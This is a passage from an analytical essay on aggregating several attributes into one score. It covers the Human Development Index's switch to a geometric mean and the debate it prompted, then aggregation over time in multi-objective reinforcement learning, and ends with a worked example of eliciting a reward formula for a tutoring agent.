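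Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, agrees with the objection in general but sees a case for replacing some zeros. People with no recorded income may get informal help that surveys miss, so a small positive figure may be more accurate.

### The Human Development Index

UNDP also publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), which has compared countries since 1990. Its attributes are life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP first puts each one on a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum:

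I = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For income, it takes the logarithm of all three numbers first. Until 2010, it then used the arithmetic mean of the three scores:

H = (I_LE + I_S + I_Y) / 3

where LE stands for life expectancy, S for schooling and Y for income. In 2010 it switched to the geometric mean:

H = (I_LE × I_S × I_Y)^(1/3)

UNDP replaced the old formula because it let a high score on one attribute fully make up for a low score on another. UNDP wanted the index to reflect how well-rounded a country's development was.

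In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI constant under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and lowered life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised its HDI. The highest figure was over 17,000 times the lowest, although income in the richest country was only 460 times as high as in the poorest.

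UNDP also changed the minimums and maximums when it switched to the geometric mean, but Ravallion found that these changes alone didn't explain the low implied values of a year of life. The switch itself reduced those values in all but eight of 169 countries. By contrast, Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the implied value of extra schooling was many times its economic return.

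Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, replied that these figures don't put a value on life. He argued in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and isn't a utility or welfare function. In his view, the large differences in the trade-offs show only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. He also thought the new formula had little practical effect, since it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average from 64.1% of the world's HDI to 62.3%.

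In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion pointed out that UNDP's own complaint about the old formula concerned its trade-offs. The weight on longevity itself had also fallen in poor countries, so diminishing returns to income couldn't be the whole explanation. Ravallion seems right on this point, because an index of capabilities that rises when people gain 52 cents and lose a year of life still needs a justification for that trade-off.

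Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution was a flaw, but preferred to fix it with an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. The index adds up a concave function of each attribute, so the marginal value of one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others.

### Why an extra year can add less in a poor country

If schooling and income stay fixed, the slope of the geometric index in longevity is

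H / (3 × I_LE)

because differentiating the cube root of I_LE brings down a factor of 1/3 and divides by I_LE. The arithmetic mean has a slope of 1/3 everywhere. Fleurbaey gives a general version of the formula for the whole family of power means, which makes it possible to include one halfway between the two, with an exponent p of 0.5.

| Scores for longevity, schooling and income | Arithmetic mean | Power mean, p = 0.5 | Geometric mean |
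|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

An increase in longevity adds about a third less to the geometric index in the second country than in the first. The third country is poorer than the second, but the same increase adds as much there as in the first. The slope, meaning the gain in the index per unit of longevity score, is below one third only when a country's longevity score is higher than its overall score, and above one third when it is lower. The implied value of a year of life in Zimbabwe was very low because the country's income score was about 0.01, far below its longevity score.

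Anand objects to the geometric mean mainly on ethical grounds, because it gives an extra year of life less weight where income and schooling are low, and Anand thinks that year should count equally everywhere. Anand therefore recommends going back to the arithmetic mean.

Fleurbaey replies that this confuses the benefit of an extra year with its priority. Anyone would rather spend another year of life with good health care and a decent income than in poverty, so it is reasonable for the year to add more to a rich country's score. That would make saving lives there more urgent only if the goal were to maximise the plain sum of all countries' scores, which Fleurbaey considers very unappealing. A separate welfare function can give more weight to gains in worse-off countries, but UNDP publishes only the scores.

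If world welfare is the sum of ln H over countries, the value of extra longevity is the slope divided by H, or 1/(3 × I_LE). This is 0.37 for the country at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and 0.56 for the one at (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), so the poorer country now has priority. Income and schooling no longer affect this value, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is a sum of logs.

A lifetime-additive objective cannot include this second step, because it only adds the yearly scores. A designer who wants to give priority to bad years has to build that priority into u, as the fourth root of the product does.

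### What the bounds and the logarithm contribute

Ravallion's figures combine the effects of the geometric mean with those of two other choices, the bounds and the logged income. Dividing the slope in life expectancy by the slope in income gives the implied value of a year of life in dollars. Under the geometric mean, it is

Y × ln(Y / Y_min) / (LE − LE_min)

and under the arithmetic mean, it is

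Y × ln(Y_max / Y_min) / (LE_max − LE_min)

The maximums appear only in the second formula. They set the units of each score, which matter in a sum but cancel out in a product.

In 2010, the bounds were 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy and $163 and $108,211 for income. These bounds make a year of life under the arithmetic mean worth about 10% of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe, where income was $176. Under the geometric mean, with Zimbabwe's life expectancy of about 47, a year is worth 176 × 0.077/27, or about 50 cents, which is consistent with Ravallion's figure.

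Both formulas contain the factor Y because the index uses the logarithm of income. Under the arithmetic mean, this factor alone makes a year of life worth 460 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest. The geometric mean multiplies this ratio by about 37, to 17,000. Rodríguez's explanation, that extra income does little in rich countries, therefore accounts for the ratio of 460 but not for the further increase by a factor of 37.

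The remaining factor depends heavily on the income level scored as zero, which was only $13 below Zimbabwe's actual income. With a minimum of $100, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth $3.69 instead of about 50 cents, and with a minimum of $10, it would have been worth $18.70. Zimbabwe's closeness to the minimum also explains another of Ravallion's results, cited by Anand, that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to reach the HDI of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, through longevity alone. Raising its HDI from 0.14 to 0.24 means multiplying it by about 1.7, and because of the cube root, this requires multiplying the longevity score by about 1.7³, or 5. The 27 years above the minimum life expectancy would therefore have to become about 134.

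In any product, the value of one attribute depends on how far the others are from zero. Anand gives the extreme case of a country with scores of (0.5, 0.4, 0). Raising the first score to 0.8 increases the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at 0. UNDP had defended the new formula partly by arguing that changes in any attribute shouldn't "go unnoticed". The power mean with p = 0.5 rises from 0.20 to 0.26 and still favours balanced scores.

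The index still uses the geometric mean, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). The minimums are now a life expectancy of 20 years, no schooling and an income of $100, and the maximum income is $75,000. The schooling score is an arithmetic mean of the scores for adults' years of schooling and the years children can expect, because UNDP lets one make up for the other. The latest edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), reports that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025.

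In its technical notes, UNDP calculates the HDI for Benin, which has a life expectancy of 60.8 and an income of $3,806. Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Its HDI, the geometric mean of these scores, is 0.515, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.525. The formulas above value a year of life in Benin at about $339 under the geometric mean and $388 under the arithmetic mean. The choice of mean therefore makes far less difference for a country well away from the zeros than Zimbabwe's case suggests. The choice of zero can matter more. Raising the minimum life expectancy from 20 to 40 would increase Benin's geometric figure to $666.

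UNDP calls its minimums "natural zeros". It set the life expectancy minimum at 20 years because no country had a lower figure in the twentieth century, and the income minimum at $100 because official data miss much of what people in the poorest economies produce for themselves. Fleurbaey proposes a stricter test for the geometric mean, in which zero should be a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters, much as death makes consumption worthless in the health models.

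The zero for schooling fails this test. UNDP justifies it by saying that societies can subsist without formal education, but the health and income of such societies still matter, and a geometric mean is zero whatever their levels if schooling is scored as zero. Fleurbaey suggests counting the informal education that almost everyone gets, which amounts to adding a constant to the years of schooling.

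UNDP already adds a constant when it measures inequality in schooling for another index, but only because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. It adds one year to everyone's schooling and calculates inequality as 1 − g/μ, where g is the geometric mean and μ the arithmetic mean. For two people with 0 and 8 years of schooling, this gives an inequality of 0.40. Adding a tenth of a year instead would give 0.78, and adding two years would give 0.25, so the result depends mostly on the constant.

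## Combining each period or combining the totals

UNDP scores each country once a year and doesn't add the scores across years. A designer who wants to combine periods has to decide when to apply the formula. One option is to apply it to each period's attributes and add the results, as a lifetime-additive objective does. Another is to total each attribute over an episode, apply the formula to those totals, and average the results over episodes. A third is to average the totals over episodes and then apply the formula.

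Suppose a writer scores each half of the year for achievement and rest. Doing both at once wastes time, so a mixed half-year scores only (4, 4). A half-year devoted to one of them scores 10 for it, or 12 if the whole year goes the same way. She considers three plans:

- Mix: write and rest in both halves.
- Switch: write in the first half and rest in the second.
- Toss: toss a coin each January, then spend the whole year either writing or resting.

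The table combines achievement and rest with the geometric mean.

| Plan | Yearly totals | Combine each half, then add | Combine each year's totals, then average | Average the totals, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Switch | (10, 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss | (24, 0) or (0, 24) | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each order of operations favours a different plan. The last two combine totals rather than individual periods, and are usually called the expected scalarised return and the scalarised expected return (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*). The expected scalarised return combines the totals within each episode and then averages the results across episodes. The scalarised expected return averages the totals across episodes first and then combines them.

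No plan's score falls from left to right. The same holds for any concave formula that doubles when every attribute doubles, such as the geometric mean or the minimum. Adding and averaging let a surplus in one period or episode make up for a shortage in another.

### When totals are the better guide

The Switch case supports using totals. A book finished in June is still finished in December, and the writer's rest is no worse for coming later. Scoring each half-year separately gives her 0 twice, the same score as a year with no achievement and no rest.

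Needs that can't be stored up, such as body temperature, still have to be scored period by period.

A designer can sometimes keep the per-period formula by changing an attribute. For example, someone who earns money one year and spends it the next has an uneven income. Smith and Keeney avoid this problem by multiplying health by consumption rather than income, so the money counts in the year when the person benefits from it.

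Toss is harder to defend, because each year the writer either gets no rest or achieves nothing. If achievement and rest keep their value for life, she could treat a 40-year career as one episode. Heads and tails would then nearly balance, and the expected geometric mean of her career totals would be about 11.8 per year. But if each episode affects different people, one person's surplus can't make up for another's shortage.

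Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid averaging first for a similar reason. Their attributes are the rewards of different users, and averaging first can favour a policy that leaves one user or another with nothing in every episode.

Combining each episode's totals is itself a lifetime-additive objective, with whole episodes as its periods.

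### What the agent has to remember

A per-period formula gives the agent an ordinary reward. The score for a step is u(x), whatever happened earlier, so the value of a state s follows the usual Bellman equation of reinforcement learning:

V(s) = max over actions of [u(x) + γ × average of V(s′)]

Here x is the row of attributes that the action produces, and s′ is the next state. Past rewards don't appear, because they add the same amount to every option. Once the designer has the period scores, optimising their product is no harder than optimising their sum.

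A score computed from totals doesn't separate in this way, so the best action in a given state can depend on what the agent has already received. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the score is the product of two totals and the agent can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If both totals are zero, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 10 × 0 = 0, so (1, 1) is better. If the agent is in the same state but the totals are already (0, 10), the products are 1 × 11 = 11 and 10 × 10 = 100, so (10, 0) is better.

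They solve this by including the totals so far, R, and the number of steps left, t. If W is the formula for the final totals, then without discounting

V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

V(s, R, t) = max over actions of the average of V(s′, R + x, t − 1)

The agent carries its totals forward and applies the formula only at the end.

The smallest example is a robot taxi that serves neighbourhoods A and B. It starts in A with three time slots and can complete (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) rides in A and B. No weighted sum makes (1, 1) the best outcome, but the product of the two totals does. To achieve (1, 1), the taxi serves a passenger in A, drives to B and serves another there, so it has to act differently in A before and after its first ride. Taking the product at each step would be useless here, because each ride adds to only one neighbourhood's count and every step would score 0.

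Once the state includes the totals, the designer can turn a totals-first rule back into a sum by rewarding each increase in W. Under Switch, the writer would earn 0 in the first half-year and 10 in the second. A language model needs no extra record when a judge scores its finished response, because its input already includes the text it has written so far.

### Nash welfare over an episode

Fan and colleagues study agents that maximise the expected Nash welfare of an episode, meaning the geometric mean of the users' totals. They prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every such problem, even when nothing is random. (This assumes, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP.)

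The proof starts from the problem of dividing items among people, where each person's utility is the sum of the values they place on the items they receive. An agent sees the items one at a time and gives each to one person. If it could always get close to the best Nash welfare, it would solve the division problem, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

With a plain sum, the same task is easy because the agent gives each item to whoever values it most. There is also an efficient method for combining the average totals, where the agent can in effect split an item by tossing a coin for it.

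An agent that ignores the past can achieve much lower Nash welfare. In one of the paper's examples, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to everyone except a user of its choice. An agent that remembers who received the first reward leaves that user out, so everyone ends up with 1. An agent that knows only the current state has to guess. It guesses correctly one time in n, and a wrong guess leaves someone with 0. With ten users, its expected Nash welfare is 0.1 instead of 1.

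Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, adapts a standard method that keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state. Welfare Q-learning stores a separate estimate for each user. To choose an action, the agent adds each user's estimate to that user's total so far and picks the action whose resulting totals have the highest Nash welfare.

The algorithm may not find the best policy, because its updates assume that the agent will make later choices without considering the past. Fan and colleagues also present a proof that the table converges, but the step requiring an update to bring any two tables closer together looks doubtful. Suppose two actions offer (1, 4) and (4, 1), which have the same product. A tiny difference between two tables can then make their updates use different pairs, and the updated entries can differ by almost 3.

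In simulations, Welfare Q-learning did better than the alternatives tested. One simulation modeled a taxi service with a separate attribute for each route. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare there, but did worse when the agent ignored its past totals. Even the best weighted sum had the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route.

In the other simulation, the agent collected gold, gems and swords. The agent using a weighted sum neglected swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems. The Nash agent collected a similar mixture in both cases, as expected, because the Nash formula's ranking doesn't depend on units.

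### A guarantee for a few attributes

Peng and colleagues solve their extended Bellman equation directly, after rounding the totals down to points on a grid. If small changes in the totals never change the score much, a fine enough grid guarantees a policy as close to the best as the designer wants. This is compatible with the hardness result because computation grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If each attribute's total grows by at most 1 per step over 100 steps, a grid with a spacing of 1 has about 10,000 points for two attributes and 10 billion for five.

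They compared the method with several others in a simulated taxi service. The table gives the geometric mean of the totals. "Rotation" means following the best policy for each attribute in turn, each for a fixed time.

| Attributes | Grid method | Rotation | Welfare Q-learning | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0 |
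| 5 | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 | 0 |

The grid method didn't always score highest. With two attributes and the minimum as the formula, it scored 3.00 and rotation scored 4.07, presumably because the grid was coarser than the guarantee requires. The method also had a complete model of the simulated city, where nothing happened by chance. Peng and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for agents that must learn the model, but don't test it.

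### What justifies adding over time

Combining attributes in each period and then adding the results has the practical advantage of simpler computation. Its theoretical justification comes from axioms about preferences between histories.

Let t·g be the history that begins with step t and continues with history g, and give the empty history a utility of 0. In terms of utility, temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that Bowling and colleagues add to those of expected utility, says that

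u(t·g) − u(t·h) = γ(t) × (u(g) − u(h))

Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. If h is empty, this becomes

u(t·g) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(g)

The utility of t alone is its reward. Applying the equation to each step of g in turn gives a discounted sum of rewards.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show what weaker and stronger axioms would give. Memorylessness says that the past never changes which of two futures is better. It leads to

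u(t·g) = r(t) + m(t) × u(g)

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, even one above 1. This includes some objectives that multiply over time. For example, if utility is the total proportional growth of an investment, a year that multiplies its value by 1.2 has a reward of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1.2.

Their stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, which gives a plain sum. A better first part followed by a better second part then always makes a better whole. This can fail under memorylessness. Suppose one life has a first year with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1, and the rest of it is worth 10. Another has a first year with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the rest of it is worth 11. The second life is better in both parts, but its total is 2 + 0.1 × 11 = 3.1, while the first life's total is 1 + 1 × 10 = 11.

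Combining each episode's totals violates memorylessness, as the choice between (1, 1) and (10, 0) showed. Rules based on average totals can also violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues give an example, which can be put in terms of profit and safety. Suppose an agent must maximise average profit without letting average safety fall below 0. Policy A averages 0.5 for profit and 0 for safety. Policy B averages 1 and −1, which breaks the constraint, so A is better. If each policy is mixed equally with a third that gives 0 for profit and 1 for safety, the preference reverses, because both mixtures satisfy the constraint and the one containing B has the higher profit, 0.5 against 0.25.

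The axioms for adding rewards over time don't determine the formula used within each period. Any reward function produces preferences that satisfy them, whether the designer multiplies correctness by brevity at each step or adds the two. The formulas aren't interchangeable, though, because the reward function for given preferences is unique except for its unit. Its zero is also fixed, because histories can differ in length.

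### What step-by-step rewards can't express

Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward for each step usually cannot reproduce a totals-first rule if the agent has no memory. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. Making a single policy optimal is easy, since the designer can reward the agent for following it.

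Their first theorem, whose proof is related to Harsanyi's theorem, covers rules based on the average totals of several attributes. If a step-by-step reward ranks policies in the same order as such a rule, then a weighted sum of the attributes does too. It follows that no step-by-step reward can reproduce the minimum of the average totals, except in trivial cases, such as when the same attribute is always lowest.

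Another theorem implies that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no step-by-step reward can add up to the logarithm of another reward's total on every possible trajectory. One more point raises the logarithm by 0.69 if the total was 1, but by only 0.11 if it was 9, so the reward would have to depend on the past. An exception is an environment where only one path leads to each state, because the state then determines the whole history.

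Both theorems are about functions of totals. A logarithm or product of the attributes within a single step is an ordinary reward, so neither theorem restricts it.

### Attributes with different discount rates

Combining the attributes in each period forces them to share a discount rate, because only the combined score is left to discount. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can go wrong if the attributes have different rates. In its example, an agent chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

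| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that, under mild technical conditions, no general method of combining such objectives avoids this problem while meeting three requirements. The combined preferences must obey the expected-utility axioms, the agent's preferences today about tomorrow must match those it will have tomorrow, and the agent must be indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good under each separate objective.

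The solution is to let the weights depend on the past, with each shrinking at its objective's discount rate. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. The agent therefore keeps to its plan, and only has to remember one number per objective. A disadvantage is that the first day's preferences control every later day, so Pitis also proposes a version in which their influence gradually fades.

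### Whether people add over time

A sum of utilities over periods cannot represent intertemporal correlation aversion, the dislike of good periods occurring with other good periods and bad with bad. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2009 test for this aversion in a representative sample of 413 Danish adults.

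Participants chose between lotteries that made payments on two dates, two weeks to a year apart. One lottery paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other. The alternative paid either the large amount twice or the small amount twice. In one version, the amounts were 3,850 and 100 kroner. Separate tasks measured participants' risk aversion and discounting, since both affect these choices.

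The researchers fitted a totals-first formula that adds the discounted utilities of the two payments and raises the sum to the power 1 − η. If η is 0, the formula is a plain sum, and a positive η means correlation aversion. They estimated η at 0.32, significantly above 0. An even chance of receiving 3,850 kroner twice or 100 kroner twice has an expected total of 3,950 kroner. The researchers estimated that people would give up 1,522 kroner of that total to avoid the risk, including 612 kroner due to correlation aversion.

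Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured this attitude without assuming a particular utility function. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam how much money today would be as good as a lottery that paid 5 or 10 euros on each of two dates. Depending on the lottery, the second payment always matched the first, always differed from it, or was independent of it.

On average, students valued differing payments more than matching ones, by 6% to 8% of the value they gave to independent payments. But when Rohde and Yu compared each student's value for independent payments with their values for matching and for differing ones, 31% to 39% of students were correlation averse, 31% to 46% were neutral, and 21% to 31% preferred more correlation.

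Most students also had different attitudes to correlation in the two comparisons, which is inconsistent with expected utility even if utility isn't additive over time. Measurement error could explain some of this, because both comparisons use the value of the independent payments. A student who overstated that value would seem averse to correlation in one comparison and attracted to it in the other.

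A more serious problem is that people can save money. Someone who pools the two payments gets 15 euros for certain if they differ, and either 10 or 20 euros if they match. Ordinary risk aversion about the total would make this person prefer differing payments, even if their welfare adds up over time. Andersen and colleagues assume that participants couldn't freely borrow and save to rearrange their payments. Choices about health would be better evidence, because nobody can move a healthy year from one part of life to another, but neither experiment included such choices.

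### Whether a designer should copy correlation aversion

These experiments are not a good reason to build correlation aversion into an agent by default. The average effect in Rotterdam was small, many participants didn't show it, and preferences about small payments may not apply to other attributes. Correlation aversion would also be hard to justify when each episode serves a different customer, because a good answer for one customer would count for less if earlier customers had also received good answers.

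A designer may still have reason to avoid failures that happen together. A company might survive bad service to half its customers but not to all of them, and a sum over episodes can't represent this difference. For one person's life, the case is stronger if, after careful thought, that person would rather have one good year for certain than an even chance of two or none.

Such a designer could use Keeney's formula across years, with a negative K. If v₁ is the first year's utility, the formula has Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memoryless form:

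U = v₁ + (1 + Kv₁) × (utility of the remaining years)

With K at −0.5, a year worth 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.55, and a year worth 0.1 has a multiplier of 0.95. A good year therefore makes later years count for less, but it scales every option for those years by the same factor, so the agent can choose the best option without remembering how good earlier years were. With Andersen and colleagues' formula, the agent would have to keep a running total.

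## Specifying and justifying a formula for an agent with many episodes

Suppose an agent tutors students in mathematics over many sessions. Each session has a learning score a and a wellbeing score b, both from 0 to 1. The designer can ask a panel of teachers questions about value. The teachers' answers below are invented, but a real designer would take the same steps.

### The period

A single message is too short a period to score separately. Asking a student to try the next step alone teaches nothing at that moment, so scoring each message would discourage it. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years Based on Health and Consumption* (Cookson, Skarda and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar reason for not valuing consumption minute by minute. Just after a hearty meal, wellbeing depends more on what someone ate a few minutes ago than on what they are eating now.

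Even an episode that covers a whole session can be too short to capture the benefits of a tutor's choices. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained tutors on conversations about one problem each and rewarded them according to how much a simulated student improved. The trained tutor stopped setting independent work altogether. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of such work appear over several problems, after the episode has ended.

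A period of one term would be long enough, but the agent would get only one score per term. Combining the term's totals would also let pleasant sessions in May make up for miserable ones in March. The designer therefore keeps the session as the period but tests the student at the start of the next session, so that the learning score reflects any practice in between.

### Zero points and floors

Macina and colleagues measure learning as a share of the possible improvement. A student who could solve 40% of problems of a given kind before the session and 70% afterwards has gained 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the session scores 0.5. The final test uses a new version of the problem and shows the simulated student only its own side of the conversation.

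On this scale, 0 means no improvement, and a student who ends up more confused would get a negative score. The designer sets a floor of 0 to keep the scale simple. A harmful session then scores the same as a useless one, so the designer also has to keep a separate count of students who got worse.

For wellbeing, 0 is a session that makes the student want to give up the subject, and 1 is a session the student would gladly repeat. The score comes from asking students. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI judge to rate the tutor's emotional support. These ratings are easier to collect, but they measure what the tutor does, not how the student feels. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) warns against rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. A tutor rewarded for encouraging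 phrases will produce them whether or not they help the student.

### The weights

The designer first tests additive independence by asking the teachers whether an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) is better or worse than an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Suppose the teachers prefer the first gamble, because students who learn a lot in a miserable session tend not to come back and build on it. Learning and wellbeing are then complements, and a plain sum can't represent the teachers' preferences.

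The designer can measure how strong the effect is with a method from multi-criteria decision analysis, which health insurers can use to decide which medicines to cover. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* (Zamora, Garrison and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for health and consumption. A decision-maker chooses between a guaranteed outcome, with the best health and the lowest consumption, and a lottery that gives either the best of both or the worst of both. The weight on health is the probability of getting the best of both at which the decision-maker finds the lottery and the guaranteed outcome equally good. *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System* (2013) describes software that shows users a series of such lotteries and calculates the formula from their answers.

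Suppose that the teachers consider a session at (1, 0) exactly as good as a 40% chance of (1, 1) and a 60% chance of (0, 0), and that they give the same answer for (0, 1). Both weights are then 0.4. Since Keeney's formula has to give (1, 1) a utility of 1,

1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)² = 1 + 0.8K + 0.16K²

Subtracting 1 + 0.8K from both sides leaves 0.2K = 0.16K², so K = 1.25. (K = 0 also solves the equation, but it would give (1, 1) a utility of only 0.8.) The interaction term is 1.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the formula is

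u = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.2ab

The formula matches the teachers' first answer, because it gives the gamble they preferred an expected utility of 0.5 and the other 0.4. It also assumes that their attitude to gambles on learning is the same at every level of wellbeing, and vice versa. The designer can check this by asking them about the same learning gamble twice, with wellbeing fixed at 0.2 and then at 0.9.

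As Zamora and colleagues point out, the weights make sense only together with the ranges of the scores. Suppose that wellbeing never falls below 0.5 in practice, and the designer relabels 0.5 as zero. The same preferences now give weights of 0.625 for learning and 0.25 for wellbeing, with a K of 0.8. Wellbeing has a lower weight only because moving it from its worst to its best level is now a smaller change. When the designer asks how important wellbeing is, the answer has no clear meaning unless the question specifies those two levels.

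Equal weights don't imply a one-for-one trade-off either. One point of learning is worth (0.4 + 0.2b)/(0.4 + 0.2a) points of wellbeing, which is 0.79 when learning is 0.9 and wellbeing is 0.3.

Designers who skip these questions still end up with weights. Chang and colleagues score eight aspects of tutoring and weight them equally, so emotional support gets an eighth of the total. Splitting one of the other aspects in two would reduce that share to a ninth, even though nobody had decided that emotional support matters less.

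### Three session histories

The next table compares three histories of two sessions each. The sum gives each attribute a weight of 0.5.

| History | Session 1 | Session 2 | Sum | Product | Elicited formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Split | (1, 0.05) | (0.05, 1) | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Uneven | (0.9, 0.9) | (0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

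Each formula ranks a different history first. Split ranks first under the sum because it has the highest total score, and Uneven ranks first under the product because of its one excellent session. Steady ranks first under the elicited formula, but only by 0.02, so a small change in the weights could reverse the order.

### Even and uneven histories

The elicited formula still gives each score constant returns. When both scores are s, the formula equals 0.8s + 0.2s², which curves slightly upwards. Two sessions at (0.5, 0.5) total 0.9, while one at (1, 1) and one at (0, 0) total 1, so the agent would choose the uneven pair.

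The designer asks the teachers what level s would make two sessions at (s, s) as good as one perfect session and one worthless one. The formula implies an answer of about 0.55. Suppose that the teachers say 0.3, because a worthless session can put a student off for weeks. Replacing each score by its square root fits this answer almost exactly:

u = 0.4√a + 0.4√b + 0.2√(ab)

At (0.3, 0.3) this equals 0.498, so two such sessions total almost 1. Taking square roots leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the weights and the answer about coincidence stay the same. One question about both scores together can't show that learning and wellbeing need the same curve, so the designer should also ask about each separately.

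This choice also fixes how the agent treats risk within a session. A fair coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) has an expected utility of ½u(1, 1) + ½u(0, 0), which is half the total for a history with one session of each kind. If teachers consider two sessions at (0.3, 0.3) as good as that history, the formula must give a certain (0.3, 0.3) the same value as the coin toss. If they also say that only a certain (0.5, 0.5) would match the coin toss, no formula that adds expected utilities over sessions can fit both answers.

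The designer can show the teachers the conflict and ask again. If they stand by both answers, the one about histories probably deserves more weight. An agent that takes the same fifty-fifty gamble in a thousand sessions will produce about five hundred of each result, so the answer about mixed histories is closer to a judgement of what the agent will do. The designer could instead give up simple addition over sessions, which would make the value of one session depend on the others.

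### The neutral session

No session has a negative utility yet, so an agent that can schedule its own sessions would gain by adding more for as long as students turned up. The earlier questions can't fix this because they all compare histories of equal length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same problem in functions learned from people's choices, which fit those choices equally well whatever constant is added to the function.

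The designer therefore asks the teachers which session would be exactly as good for the student as an hour off. Suppose they choose (0.25, 0.25), which has a utility of 0.45. The designer subtracts 0.45 from every session's utility and assigns 0 to all time after tutoring ends. A further session at (0.36, 0.36) now adds 0.10, and one at (0.16, 0.16) subtracts 0.10, so the agent does best to stop when it can offer only sessions like the second.

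An agent could still gain by cutting a good hour into four short sessions. Multiplying each session's net utility by its length in hours prevents this, as long as the split doesn't change the scores. Cookson and colleagues treat time this way, so half a year at a quality of 1 counts as half a year of good life.

In simulated robotics, designers often add an "alive bonus" to each step's reward. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that this bonus can remove the incentive to end an episode early. A bonus chosen only to keep the agent going would be wrong for a tutor, because its students have other things to do.

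The neutral value controls the number of sessions but not how long each one lasts. Chang and colleagues scored whole conversations, and reinforcement learning increased their average length from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds, presumably because longer conversations got higher ratings. They then divided the ratings into five levels and made extra turns reduce only the part of a rating above its level's lower edge. A rating of 0.7, in the level from 0.6 to 0.8, can fall towards 0.6 but never below it, so brevity can't outweigh a whole level of quality. In the final version, conversations averaged 6.9 rounds.

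### A published specification

Cookson and colleagues had to make similar choices for a measure of health and consumption meant for evaluating public policies. Such measures are sometimes called wellbeing-adjusted life years, but they dislike the sound of "WALY" and call theirs the wellbeing QALY. The score for a year is

w = h + u(c) − 1

where h is the usual health score and

u(c) = (m^(1−η) − c^(1−η)) / (m^(1−η) − s^(1−η))

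Lifetime wellbeing is the sum of the yearly scores. The formula has three parameters, which Cookson and colleagues present as value judgements for the decision-maker:

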